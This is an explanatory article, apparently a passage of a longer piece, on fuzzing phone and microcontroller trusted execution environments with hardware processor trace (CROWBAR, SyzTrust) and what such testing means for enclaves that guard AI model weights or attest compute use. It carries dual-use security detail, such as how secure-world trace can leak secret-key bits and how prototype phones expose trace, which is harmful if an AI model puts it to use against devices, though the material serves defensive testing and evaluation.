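# Fuzzing Trusted Applications with Hardware Trace, and What It Shows about Enclaves for Model Weights and Compute Attestation

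## Trusted execution environments, fuzzing and processor trace

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the main operating system and its administrator. Phones use one to store encryption keys, check fingerprints and decrypt films. Server processors and AI chips have their own TEEs, known as enclaves, and some proposals in AI governance would use them to guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) or to certify to an outside party how a chip has been used. Researchers have found flaws in phone TEEs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. This section considers whether fuzzing could also show if an enclave is fit to hold model weights or certify the use of compute, starting with phones because the published tests started there.

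### One request through TrustZone

Most phone TEEs use TrustZone, introduced in 2004 by Arm, the company behind the processor designs in most phones. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world. The secure world runs a small trusted operating system and, on top of it, trusted applications (TAs), which are programs that answer requests from the normal world. Arm's *Architecting more secure world with isolation and virtualization* mentions secure payment and media protection as uses.

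The doctoral thesis *Towards Trustworthy TrustZone-Assisted TEEs* (Cerdeira, 2024) describes how the hardware separates the secure world from the normal world. Each processor core has a bit that marks which world it is in. Every memory access includes this bit, and a controller in front of the memory blocks any access from the normal world to a secure-world address. Secure-world software, however, can read and write both its own memory and normal memory.

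Suppose an app needs a message encrypted under a key that must never enter Android's memory. *TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a TA that does this, and *CROWBAR* (Shan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the route such a request takes on phones with Qualcomm chips. The app passes a command number and the message to a software library, which passes them to a driver in the Android kernel. The app needs the driver because the instruction that switches worlds, the secure monitor call, works only from the kernel. When the driver executes that instruction, control jumps to the secure monitor, the most privileged program on the chip, which moves the core into the secure world and starts the trusted operating system. The trusted operating system identifies the requested TA, loads it if it is not already in memory, and delivers the request.

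The TA then checks that the parameters are of the expected types, copies the message into its own memory, fetches the key, encrypts the message, and writes the result into a buffer that both worlds can read. Control returns to the app by the same path, and the app reads the encrypted message without the key ever having left the secure world.

On a phone, the adversary is software in the normal world, which TEE designers assume may include the Android kernel as well as malicious apps. An attacker who controls the kernel still cannot read secure memory, but can send the secure world any request, such as one with an undefined command number or a length that does not match the data. Anything a TA reads from a request may therefore be malicious, and the TA relies on its own checks for protection.

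Those checks fail fairly often. Cerdeira and co-workers reviewed 207 vulnerability reports on five trusted operating systems and sorted the causes into architecture, hardware behaviour and implementation bugs. The implementation bugs included poor input validation. A bug in the secure world can also do more damage than one in an ordinary app, because the software there has wide access to the rest of the phone. Cerdeira and co-workers count this excess privilege among the architecture's fundamental faults.

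Fuzzing suits this situation well because the attacker works mainly by sending requests, and a fuzzer can generate millions of them. A server enclave faces a different attacker. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes confidential computing as removing the host's operating system and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) from the components a user has to trust. The cloud provider typically supplies and operates both, so the possible attackers include the machine's operator, who has physical access to it.

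### Remote attestation

The owner of model weights who wants to run them in somebody else's data centre needs evidence of which hardware and software are running there. Remote attestation is meant to supply it in a report signed by a key in the chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet's main standards body, includes protecting a machine-learning model among its use cases. In that use case, a manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the receiving device has passed attestation.

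The process starts with measurement. As the machine boots, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. The chip folds these fingerprints one after another into a special register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts late in the sequence cannot erase the record of how it came to run.

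*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how the measurement is signed. Each chip has a unique secret key fused into it, which certifies a second key, the attestation key. The attestation key signs the measurement together with details of the hardware and firmware, and a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer's root certificate. Without the chain, Gloria Z points out, the recipient learns only that some key has signed some hash. Malware could also produce a signed hash, which is why the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls for evidence signed by hardware that a manufacturer can vouch for.

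The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, then compares the measurement with reference values, which are the fingerprints of software versions already known to be acceptable. It sends the verdict to whoever has to act on it, such as the server holding the weights. Birkholz and colleagues define these as separate roles, though one organisation may fill several of them.

If all the checks pass, the weights' owner has good reason to believe that a particular program started on a genuine chip, but not that the program is free of flaws. Gloria Z gives the example of software that, by accident or design, sends all its data to another server, even though its attestation is valid and the memory encryption works.

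A launch measurement describes the program as it was loaded. If an attacker later takes over the program with a malformed request, the measurement stays the same, and a verifier that checks only the measurement will keep accepting the program. Attestation also relies on software. Birkholz and colleagues note that the verifier must trust the device's layers, down to the lowest one that takes measurements, so a flaw in one of those layers could make the report itself false.

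Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, ask for evidence that the code is trustworthy as well as evidence of its identity. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* makes the same point about hashes, which are meaningful only once they are tied to something such as an audit. Somebody has to read the source code or test the program, for example by fuzzing it. How much a fuzzing result is worth to the verifier depends on how thorough the search was.

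### The coverage-guided loop

Purely random inputs make for a poor search. Here is a toy program that reads three characters and has a fault behind three nested checks:

```
if the first character is "b":
    if the second character is "a":
        if the third character is "d":
            crash
```

A character can take 256 values, so a random input has a (1/256)³ chance of reaching the crash, or about 1 in 16.8 million. Nearly all attempts fail at the first check, and the tester learns nothing from them.

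A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program execute code not reached before, even if the input otherwise fails, and builds further inputs from it.

1. **Seed.** The fuzzer picks an input from a stored collection, the corpus. At the outset this usually holds a few sensible inputs that the tester has supplied.
2. **Mutation.** It alters a copy of the seed. AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, has 32 kinds of alteration, from flipping one bit to deleting a whole block of bytes. In its main stage it applies between 2 and 16 of them in a row, according to Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*.
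3. **Execution.** The program runs on the altered input. If it crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.
4. **Coverage map.** The run leaves marks in a table. In AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, the table takes up 64 kilobytes, and each entry counts how often execution went from one particular block of code to another.
5. **Selection.** If the table shows a step between blocks that no earlier input produced, the new input joins the corpus. Otherwise the fuzzer normally throws it away.

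*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes a refinement to AFL's selection rule. AFL also counts an input as new if it takes some step twice where earlier inputs took it once. It ignores a change from 101 times to 102, because keeping such inputs would fill the corpus with near-duplicates.

On the toy program, the loop can use a simple mutation that picks one of the three characters at random and replaces it with a random value. The seed is "xyz". The chance that a mutation puts "b" in first place is 1/3 × 1/256, or 1 in 768. When that happens, the program passes the first check and runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps the input, "byz". The chance of getting from "byz" to "baz" is also 1 in 768, as is the chance of getting from "baz" to "bad". Each stage takes 768 attempts on average, so all three take 2,304, compared with 16.8 million.

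Guidance helps because the attempts needed for each check are added instead of multiplied. With *n* checks, random inputs need 256ⁿ attempts on average, while guided ones need *n* × 256*n*. The toy program, from Böhme and colleagues, has four checks, so the averages are about 4.3 billion and 4,096.

These are best cases because they assume that the fuzzer always works on its most advanced seed, whereas an actual fuzzer also spends time on seeds that lead nowhere. Böhme and colleagues estimate that a fixed allotment of about 65,000 mutations per seed would raise the number of inputs needed for the four-check program to about 260,000, which is still a tiny fraction of 4.3 billion.

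*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, runs the four-check program on 30,000 inputs mutated from the word "good". The fuzzer passed only the first check without feedback and three of the four with it. With feedback, its corpus grew from "good" to include "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", each matching one more letter of the crashing input than the one before.

The method depends on the program checking its input in separate steps. If the toy program had compared all three characters at once, getting the first letter right would not have led to any new code, and coverage alone would have left the odds at 1 in 16.8 million. Code that verifies a cryptographic signature before doing anything else poses the same problem on a far larger scale.

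### Instrumentation and hardware trace

The fuzzing loop needs a record of which code ran. This usually comes from instrumentation, which is code added to the program to track which parts run. AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch, usually while compiling the source code. Without source code, a tester can insert the instructions into the compiled binary or run the binary in an emulator that records which code runs.

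None of this carries over easily to a TA on a commercial phone. Outsiders rarely have the source code, and altering the binary invalidates its signature, which the trusted operating system checks before loading the TA. That check depends on a chain of earlier ones, starting with code in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. A debugger in Android doesn't help either, because the isolation that keeps attackers out of secure memory also keeps the debugger out. Mao and colleagues conclude that a tester working on the device itself gets only the TEE's log output, so they turn to emulation, though imitating a proprietary operating system is laborious.

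That leaves black-box fuzzing, in which the tester sends requests and sees only return codes, log messages and reboots. If the toy program were a TA that returned the same error code for "xyz", "byz" and "baz", the tester could not tell that the second and third inputs had made progress, and would be guessing blindly again.

Hardware trace avoids this problem because the processor itself records which branches execute, so the signed program doesn't have to be modified. Many Arm chips include CoreSight, a family of debug components meant for engineers developing the phone. One of them, the Embedded Trace Macrocell (ETM), attaches to the processor core and records the flow of instructions without slowing the core down.

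Shan and colleagues show that the ETM produces output mainly where the flow of the program can change. For a conditional branch, it records whether the program took the branch. Where the destination depends on a value computed during the run, it records the address. It leaves out the ordinary instructions in between, since anyone who has the binary can fill them in. In the toy program, each check might compile to a branch that jumps to the exit on failure. The input "xyz" would then leave the single mark "taken", "byz" would leave "not taken, taken", and "baz" would leave "not taken, not taken, taken". These marks distinguish the three inputs, and a fuzzer can convert such marks into entries in its coverage map.

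On the Arm generation used in most of the phones that Shan and colleagues examined, this type of trace unit cannot log the values a program reads or writes, so a trace shows the path a TA took but not the key it handled. Testers may also have no trace at all. Arm lets each manufacturer decide, using fuses in the chip, whether CoreSight works while the core is in the secure world, and on most retail phones it is now disabled there.

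## CROWBAR: fuzzing trusted applications on phones with processor trace

Shan and colleagues worked around the locks on retail phones mainly by buying prototypes, which manufacturers build to check a hardware design before mass production. Secure-world trace often still works on prototypes. Their system, CROWBAR, feeds the trace to AFL++, which can then use coverage to guide its fuzzing of a closed-source TA in the secure world of a real phone.

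Ricerca Security, in *ARMored CoreSight* (2021), had already released a mode of AFL++ that gets coverage from CoreSight, Arm's trace hardware, when the tester has no source code, but it was for ordinary programs. In CROWBAR, the fuzzer runs in the normal world and its target runs in the secure world, and much of the design deals with the problems this separation causes.

### The four parts

Shan and colleagues divide CROWBAR into a fuzzer, a state manager, trace collection and trace integration.

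The fuzzer needs good seeds, because a TA rejects a request with an undefined command number almost at once. Shan and colleagues recorded the requests that Android's own software sends to TAs in normal use, and collected about 100 commands with their data. AFL++ mutates these into plain byte strings, but requests to a TA must follow a fixed format, so a small wrapper program packs each string into a request and sends it through the usual kernel driver. The wrapper then reads the reply. An error code may only mean that the TA rejected a bad command, so CROWBAR also checks the Android kernel's log for signs of a crash and reports the result to AFL++.

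CROWBAR has a state manager because a TA stays in memory between requests and keeps the results of earlier ones. An encryption TA, for example, might reject requests to encrypt until another request has selected a key. The same request can therefore succeed or fail depending on what came before it. This disrupts the fuzzing loop, because AFL++ assumes that an input that reached new code once will reach it again. CROWBAR tracks the TA's state alongside the fuzzer and reloads the TA if it is no longer in memory. The paper gives few details about this part and does not explain how CROWBAR would return a TA to its state from about a hundred requests earlier.

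The processor core that runs the TA also runs Android and the trusted operating system, so the few relevant branches would be hard to find in a full trace. CROWBAR therefore records only secure-world code that runs with an application's privileges. Recording starts just before a request and stops when the TA has finished.

Other TAs can still appear in the trace because they run with the same privileges. The trace unit can single out one program only if the operating system labels the programs it runs. Shan and colleagues found that almost no trusted operating system does this properly, so they hold back requests to all other TAs during a test.

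As a result, the fuzzer gets no coverage feedback from the trusted operating system. A request may well reach new code there, but AFL++ doesn't count this as new coverage and normally discards the input. CROWBAR therefore tests the trusted operating system only incidentally, while searching the TA.

### From trace to coverage map

Trace integration, the fourth part, turns the processor's record of addresses and taken or not-taken choices into marks in AFL++'s table. With the binary in hand, a tester could combine the two and list every block of code that ran. Shan and colleagues judged this too slow to do after every request, and unnecessary for guiding a fuzzer. They hash the items directly. The hash here is a fast one that turns any input into a position in the table, and CROWBAR adds one to the counter at that position. An address gives the first position, and the choices that follow it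 give a chain of further ones:

```
position 0 = hash(address)
position 1 = hash(address, first choice)
position 2 = hash(position 1, second choice)
position 3 = hash(position 2, third choice)
```

When the next address turns up in the trace, a new chain begins.

Take the three-letter toy program from the previous section, and suppose the trace starts with the address A. Writing T for taken (a failed check) and N for not taken, and naming each position after the items that went into it, the four inputs leave these marks:

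| Input | Choices in the trace | Positions marked | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "xyz" | T | A, A-T | A, A-T |
| "byz" | N, T | A, A-N, A-NT | A-N, A-NT |
| "baz" | N, N, T | A, A-N, A-NN, A-NNT | A-NN, A-NNT |
| "bad" | N, N, N | A, A-N, A-NN, A-NNN | A-NNN |

Every input marks at least one position that the inputs above it did not, so AFL++ keeps "byz" and "baz" and mutates them further, as it would with an instrumented program.

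The toy program's checks are nested, which makes the method look better than it does when checks are independent. Each position in the method's table represents the whole history of choices since the last address, whereas AFL's table records individual steps between blocks. A TA might check three optional settings in a request and run a little extra code for each one that is on. An ordinary coverage table distinguishes two outcomes per check, six in all. The first input covers three of them, and each later input must add at least one more to be kept, so the fuzzer keeps at most four inputs. In the hashed chain, each of the eight possible combinations ends at a different position, so the fuzzer may keep all eight. With ten settings, the limit is 11 inputs for the ordinary table and 1,024 for the hashed chain, and nearly all of the 1,024 run code that the fuzzer has already seen.

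Loops cause the same problem. In a hashed chain, the 102nd repetition of a step adds another branch outcome to the history and so counts as a new position. This brings back the near-duplicates that AFL's rule on repeat counts keeps out. Address records limit the problem because each one starts a new chain. The trace unit normally writes an address record when a function returns, so code that calls many small functions produces many of them, while a long function with many branches may produce few.

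Yue, Jin and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice in *Efficiently Rebuilding Coverage in Hardware-Assisted Greybox Fuzzing*, using ten ordinary programs in the normal world of an Arm development board. They ran two versions of Ricerca Security's tool, one that reconstructs the steps between blocks from the binary and one that hashes the trace directly. They also ran their own tool, Stalker, which computes a fast hash for every input, reruns the inputs that look new with a more detailed trace, and adds only those that still look new to the corpus. The figures are averages for 24 hours of fuzzing. The column of distinct inputs shows how many of the inputs kept would also have counted as new under AFL's own rule.

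| Version | Runs | Inputs kept | Distinct inputs | Branches reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the binary | 6.35 million | 5,343 | 2,519 | 5,269 |
| Direct hashing | 12.59 million | 97,370 | 990 | 3,929 |
| Stalker | 16.45 million | 6,124 | 4,038 | 6,527 |

Direct hashing allowed twice as many runs as reconstruction but reached a quarter fewer branches. About 99% of the inputs it kept were redundant, and the fuzzer spent its time mutating them. Stalker repeated only about a tenth of its runs and did better than either. Hashing is therefore useful for its speed, but not as the only test of which inputs to keep.

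The table's fixed size is a related weakness. When Yue and colleagues switched off the part of Stalker that clears useless marks, the table for one program was almost full after four hours. Once most positions have a mark, a new path has little chance of landing on an empty one. The fuzzer reached 7,412 branches in that program, compared with 9,380 with clearing on.

These results apply only roughly to CROWBAR. Its hashing scheme differs in detail from the one in the experiment, and it runs so slowly on a phone that a corpus would take much longer to bloat. But wasting runs on duplicates does more harm when a fuzzer is slow. The loss affects only the guidance, because a tester who wants to know exactly which code an input reached can run it again and reconstruct the path from the binary.

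### What the tests found

Shan and colleagues ran CROWBAR on prototypes of Google's Pixel 3 and Pixel 4, which run Qualcomm's trusted operating system on Qualcomm chips, and on the NVIDIA TX2, a development board that runs Google's trusted operating system, Trusty. They tested five closed-source TAs that came with the phones and found three distinct crashes. They describe the crashes as new based on a review of earlier TrustZone fuzzing research, so the manufacturers may already have known of them. They did not examine whether an attacker could exploit them.

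To check the system itself, they also planted a memory error in one of the TX2's sample TAs, a program that handles hardware keys. CROWBAR triggered the error within ten minutes without being given the command number that led to it. Ten minutes is about 6,000 requests at the board's speed of about 10 runs a second. The test shows that the whole chain works, from mutating the request to detecting the crash. However, one error is a small sample, and it is less clear how hard this one was to reach.

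On the Pixels, CROWBAR managed about 14 runs a second on the TAs that manage encryption keys and check the owner's PIN. Ordinary programs run far faster, as the millions of daily runs in the Stalker experiment show. Tracing does not seem to be the main cause of the difference, because TEEzz, a fuzzer that tests phones without any trace, managed about 10 requests a second on the same kinds of TA, according to *LightEMU* (Shan, Nissankararao and colleagues, 2023). *LightEMU* attributes most of the delay on the phones to reboots, because a crash in the secure world often crashes the whole phone.

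Guidance is almost necessary at such speeds. At 14 runs a second, running the 4.3 billion random inputs that the four-check toy program needs would take almost ten years, while running the 260,000 guided inputs would take about five hours.

The published evaluation does not test this argument from arithmetic, however. Shan and colleagues report no run of CROWBAR with the trace feedback turned off. The recorded requests gave the fuzzer valid command numbers and well-formed data from the start, and simple mutations of those might have been enough to cause the three crashes. They also do not report how much of each TA's code the fuzzer reached or how long it ran on the phones. The results show that trace-guided fuzzing of a closed TA on a phone is feasible, as Shan and colleagues also say, but not how much the trace contributed.

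### Reboots, moving addresses and small buffers

Besides taking time, a reboot erases the state that previous requests had built up in the TA, and Shan and colleagues say they found it difficult to get the fuzzing back to where it had been. Easily triggered crashes are a particular problem. With source code, a tester would fix the bug and continue, but nobody outside the manufacturer can do this with a signed TA, so mutated inputs may trigger the same crash repeatedly, with a reboot each time.

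The TA may also reload at a different address. Manufacturers including Qualcomm and Samsung load each TA at a random place in memory, a standard defence that makes memory errors harder to exploit. As a result, the same path looks new after every reload in a coverage map that hashes addresses. If a TA loads at address 1,000, one of its branches might be at 1,040. If it next loads at 5,000, that branch is at 5,040, which hashes to a different position in the map.

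The distance from the start is 40 in both cases, so measuring every address from a fixed point inside the TA solves the problem. Shan and colleagues found such a point in a routine that Qualcomm's system always calls after loading a TA. The method works only on Qualcomm devices over which the tester has full administrative control.

The other weakness is the small size of the trace buffer. The trace unit can produce data faster than the chip can move it into main memory, so an on-chip buffer holds the data in the meantime. According to Shan and colleagues, the buffer they read from typically holds 4 to 16 kilobytes. A request that runs through many branches can fill it, and some of the trace is then lost. CROWBAR stops recording as soon as the TA finishes, which reduces stray data but doesn't keep a long request from filling the buffer.

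When parts of the trace are missing, the fuzzer can count the same path as new more than once, because the gaps can fall in different places on different runs. Yue and colleagues saw this on their development board, which has a 64-kilobyte buffer, when they fuzzed an assembler (a program that turns low-level code into machine instructions) on a fast processor core at full speed. About 41% of the runs overflowed the buffer. The fuzzer kept 22,073 inputs, but only 4,676 were distinct when the researchers rechecked them at a speed that caused no overflow. Stalker can slow the processor down when overflows become frequent. With this feature on, only 2.5% of runs overflowed, and the fuzzer reached 5,649 branches instead of 5,188, even though it ran fewer inputs.

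### Which devices allow it

Shan and colleagues bought nine prototype phones from seven vendors, through eBay and other second-hand markets, and also examined three production phones. They could trace the secure world on four of the twelve: prototypes of the Pixel 3 XL, the Pixel 4 and the Xiaomi A2, and the production Pixel 2, whose maker had left trace on. They had both a prototype and a production Pixel 4, with the same chip, and trace worked on the prototype but was off in the production model.

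Android's *Collect ETM data for AutoFDO*, a guide for developers who use trace to speed up software, is consistent with this account. On the Arm generation in these phones, trace is part of the external debug interface, which manufacturers typically use only internally. For Pixels from the Pixel 4 onwards, the guide lists support on two kinds of pre-production unit. Google's engineers have a supply of these units, but outsiders have to buy them on sites like eBay.

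The supply of prototypes on eBay is too unreliable for a testing programme. Manufacturers control prototypes strictly until the phone is on sale, then destroy them or let them go to collectors, employees and second-hand dealers. Prototypes can run the same firmware as retail phones, but they carry development keys, so features that depend on the manufacturer's real keys, such as fingerprint unlocking and secure payment, do not work. This matters for testing TAs because phones have a TEE partly to support those features.

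Even the right sort of device often proved unusable. On a Huawei prototype, the chip permitted secure-world trace, but the kernel crashed whenever the researchers tried to access the trace components. On two Motorola prototypes, the display stopped working with the kernel the researchers had compiled. Each manufacturer connects the trace components differently and seldom publishes how, so the work has to be repeated for every model. Shan and colleagues themselves later called CROWBAR "highly limited" in LightEMU because of its device requirements.

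Wider use of trace on newer phones may not help people who test TAs, because a manufacturer can permit trace in the normal world while forbidding it in the secure world. The current generation of Arm designs has trace hardware that is no longer part of the external debug interface, and the Android guide expects it to be used more widely. Android Developers' *Boosting Android Performance* describes how Google already uses it on Pixel test devices in a laboratory to make Android's kernel faster, but the kernel is normal-world code. On a retail phone with secure-world trace off, the tester still has only the log output that Mao and colleagues describe.

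### A window that works for attackers too

In 2019, Ning and Zhang showed that Arm's debugging features could expose secrets from the secure world, including a fingerprint image, and many vendors disabled CoreSight in response. In a 2021 follow-up, *Revisiting ARM Debugging Features*, Ning, Wang and colleagues found most of the platforms they investigated vulnerable and proposed a defence based on virtualisation with almost no performance overhead.

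Hardware trace is a risk even without the more intrusive debugging functions. It records the path a program takes and not the values it handles, but if the program takes one branch when a bit of a secret key is 0 and another when it is 1, the path reveals the bit. TrustZone's isolation protects memory, but the trace unit records what the processor executes. *ARMOR* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that TrustZone's protections did not take hardware tracing into account.

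The feature that lets a tester see inside the secure world is also a weakness in any device that leaves it on. The *Generic Threat Model* for Trusted Firmware-A, the open-source firmware that starts many Arm devices, scores each threat by multiplying its impact by its likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Debug and trace left on without authentication scores 20 out of 25 on phones, which it classes as "critical". It advises manufacturers to disable the feature in production or put it behind authentication.

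Authentication is the more interesting option for testing because it would let the manufacturer, or an evaluator with the manufacturer's permission, trace the same hardware that customers use while keeping everyone else locked out. But the authentication mechanism must also be free of flaws, and independent researchers still need the manufacturer's consent. In its guidance for one of its reference designs, Arm tells vendors to disable debug and trace for production releases.

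The same conflict arises with a defence in software. ARMOR, built by Yue, Zhang and colleagues, protects a program by deliberately overflowing the trace buffer just before sensitive branches, which leaves gaps in the trace where an attacker would want to look. Across 16 programs, it hid about 55% of the code blocks that ran. It also cut a trace-guided fuzzer's branch coverage by 48% and its throughput by 90%. The researchers count this as a success, since attackers fuzz too. But an independent tester who has only the protected version of a program can reach only about half as many branches.

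The Trusted Firmware-A threat model also has a column for servers, which lists debug and trace as "N/A". Its developers assume that attacks requiring physical access are unlikely in a server environment. That is reasonable for a company running its own software in its own building, but not for an enclave that has to protect model weights from the data centre's operator. The developers have a separate threat model for Arm's confidential-computing architecture, and a remote party would want attestation of such a machine to cover the state of its debug and trace features.

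## SyzTrust: fuzzing trusted operating systems on small devices

CROWBAR gets no coverage feedback from the trusted operating system underneath the TA it tests. Flaws there can do more damage, because an attacker who takes over the trusted operating system can also reach the TAs that run on it. *SyzTrust* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer for trusted operating systems on microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers in products such as smart locks, security keys and drones.

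Arm's microcontrollers have their own version of TrustZone, which separates the worlds by memory address and switches between them without a secure monitor. Much as on a phone, TAs call the trusted operating system for services such as encryption, and SyzTrust tests those calls.

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One sends malicious data to an honest TA, which passes it on in a call. The other has put a malicious TA in the secure world. SyzTrust makes its calls from a TA that the researchers wrote, which passes on whatever it receives. A crash therefore shows that a TA can bring down the trusted operating system. Whether an attacker in the normal world can do the same depends on what a product's TAs check before passing data on.

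### A PC, a probe and a board

The chips don't have enough storage to hold both the TEE and a fuzzer. In a 2024 conference talk, Wang and colleagues described a chip with 512 kilobytes of flash storage. The TEE takes up 448 kilobytes, and even a minimal fuzzer needs 466.

SyzTrust therefore does most of its work on a PC, which generates the test cases, stores the corpus and calculates coverage. A debug probe connects the PC to a development board. The probe can control the board's chip and read and write its memory directly.

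Each test case is a sequence of calls with their arguments. The PC encodes the sequence compactly, and the probe writes it to an agreed location in the board's memory. A small normal-world program monitors that location and passes the sequence to the researchers' TA, which makes the calls one by one. Meanwhile, the probe sends the results back to the PC.

Random sequences of calls would usually fail early, since a program has to set up an encryption operation and give it a suitable key before it can encrypt anything. SyzTrust builds on Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating system kernels, which generates calls from templates. A template describes a call's arguments and marks those that must come from an earlier call's result. Wang and colleagues wrote 37 templates and 8 helpers, covering all the cryptographic calls in the TEE standard from GlobalPlatform, an industry body. For seeds, they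 recorded the calls made by the test suite of OP-TEE, an open-source TEE for larger Arm processors.

The probe resets the board before every test case, which stops one test from affecting the next. The reset is quick, unlike the reboots that slowed CROWBAR, and it loses no state that a test needs because each sequence includes its own set-up.

SyzTrust is still slow. A test case takes 6.29 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent running the calls on the chip. At that rate, a 48-hour campaign runs about 27,000 test cases.

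### Tracing one call at a time

The board's trace unit records everything the processor runs, including the normal-world program and the researchers' own TA. SyzTrust uses two filters to isolate the trusted operating system's part of the trace. For the first, the TA writes to one variable just before each call and to another just after it, and a unit in the chip detects these writes and turns tracing on and off. The second filter restricts the trace to secure-world addresses.

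CROWBAR separated the TA from the trusted operating system by privilege level. That method would not work well here, because two of the three systems that Wang and colleagues tested run some of the operating system's calls without operating-system privileges.

The board has no buffer for storing trace, so the probe streams it to the PC as the calls run. In a 48-hour run, 92% of the traces for single calls were smaller than 2 kilobytes, and tracing took less time than running the calls.

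The PC then hashes the trace directly into coverage, much as CROWBAR does. A "branch" in SyzTrust's results is an address and the branch outcomes that follow it. The branch counts are useful for comparing fuzzers on the same system, but they do not show what share of the code a fuzzer has reached.

### Internal state as a second signal

The trusted operating system allocates a cryptographic operation, loads a key, initialises the operation, uses it to process data and then frees it. The effect of a call depends on which of these stages the operation has reached, on the algorithm, and on whether the operation encrypts or decrypts.

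Coverage may not reflect these differences. In an example from Wang and colleagues, setting up an operation for DES, an old encryption algorithm, may run the same code as setting one up for AES, its successor. A fuzzer that has already tried AES would then discard the DES sequence because it adds no coverage, although a few more calls might have reached untested DES code.

Fuzzers for network servers face a similar problem. Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024) point out in *AFLNet Five Years Later* that a server may respond differently to the same message sent twice. Their fuzzer, AFLNet, infers the server's state from its response codes. Trusted operating systems don't return codes informative enough for this, so SyzTrust uses the probe to read the state from memory.

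The trusted operating system keeps two kinds of record for its cryptographic work, one for operations and one for objects such as keys. Some fields in these records hold the algorithm, the mode and the stage, but in a closed-source system the tester does not know which bytes those are. To find them, Wang and colleagues fuzzed the system for 24 hours, divided the records into four-byte pieces and excluded the pieces that took on too many values, which were probably pointers, keys or encrypted data. They then varied the algorithm, the mode and the order of calls, and kept the pieces that changed in response.

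The method picked out 84 fields across four systems. The researchers checked them against the source code where they had it, and otherwise asked five reverse engineers to analyse the binaries. Seventy of the 84 controlled what the system did next. Most of the others were harmless, such as fields holding the length of a buffer. This check measures how many of the chosen fields were right, but not how many relevant fields the method missed.

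SyzTrust treats each new combination of values as a new state. A record with two possible algorithms, two modes and four stages could have up to 16 states, even if the same few blocks of code handled them all. The fuzzer keeps a test case if it reaches either new code or a new state.

When choosing a seed to mutate, SyzTrust first picks a state, giving each one a weight of 1 divided by the number of times tests have reached it. Suppose tests have reached one state 100 times, another 10 times and a third once. The weights are 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the fuzzer picks the rarest state about 90% of the time and the most common one about 1% of the time. It then picks one of the seeds stored for that state, favouring those that cover more branches.

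### Four fuzzers on the same system

Wang and colleagues compared four fuzzers on mTower, Samsung's trusted operating system for microcontrollers, with Syzkaller as the baseline. The simplest version of SyzTrust uses extended templates and skips the step in which Syzkaller tries to shorten each sequence by removing calls one at a time. That step wastes time on mTower, where few sequences can be shortened. The third fuzzer adds state feedback but treats the full contents of the two records as the state. The full version uses only the fields that the researchers' method selected.

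Each fuzzer ran ten times for 48 hours. The first three columns of figures are averages per run, and the last is the number of distinct flaws found over all ten runs.

| Fuzzer | Branches | States | Flaws per run | Flaws over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syzkaller | 1,191 | 284 | 16 | 26 |
| SyzTrust, simplest version | 1,983 | between 284 and 2,132 | 20 | 28 |
| SyzTrust, entire records as state | below 1,983 | similar to the simplest version | 20 | 31 |
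| SyzTrust, full version | below 1,983 | 2,132 | 21 | 35 |

The simplest version had reached the most branches after 48 hours, but it found seven fewer flaws than the full version over the ten runs. State feedback slowed the full version's coverage growth because the fuzzer spent time on seeds that led to new states but no new code. In a longer run, the full version needed 74 hours to reach 1,984 branches.

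The advantage is much smaller in a single run, where the full version found 21 flaws on average and the simplest version 20. The larger gap over ten runs means the full version's runs differed more in what they found. State feedback would have made little difference to a tester who had time for only one 48-hour run.

Treating the entire record as the state helped less, because every new key or pointer then counted as a new state. The fuzzer spent much of its time on differences that did not affect the system's behavior.

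According to the paper's abstract, SyzTrust reached 66% more code coverage and 651% more state coverage than the baseline, and found 31% more flaws. No single version achieved all three gains. The code coverage figure comes from the simplest version, and the other two come from the full version. The simplest version has no state feedback, so its gain in code coverage must come from its templates and scheduling.

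The full version found eight flaws that neither Syzkaller nor the simplest version found in ten runs. Sequences of more than ten calls triggered all eight, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the flaws lie in deep states. Sequence length is weak evidence for this, because SyzTrust's test cases averaged 14.4 calls and the fuzzer does not remove unnecessary ones. The other two fuzzers' failure to find the flaws is stronger evidence, because neither uses state feedback.

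### Coverage and flaws in other programs

Researchers have long disagreed about how well coverage measures a fuzzer's performance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) argues that maximising coverage has no fundamental connection to finding bugs. It recommends judging fuzzers mainly by the bugs they find, with coverage as a secondary measure.

*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours at a time. Coverage and bugs found were very strongly correlated, but the two measures agreed only moderately on which fuzzer was better. Where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of the programs.

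Counting bugs has its own problem, because bugs are rare and chance has a large influence on the result. Madadi, Lee and colleagues, in *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), measured this influence by repeatedly splitting a set of test programs into random halves, ranking the same fuzzers on each half, and scoring how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The programs came from two standard collections, FuzzBench and Magma.

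| Rankings compared | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on both halves | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both halves | 0.37 | 0.60 |
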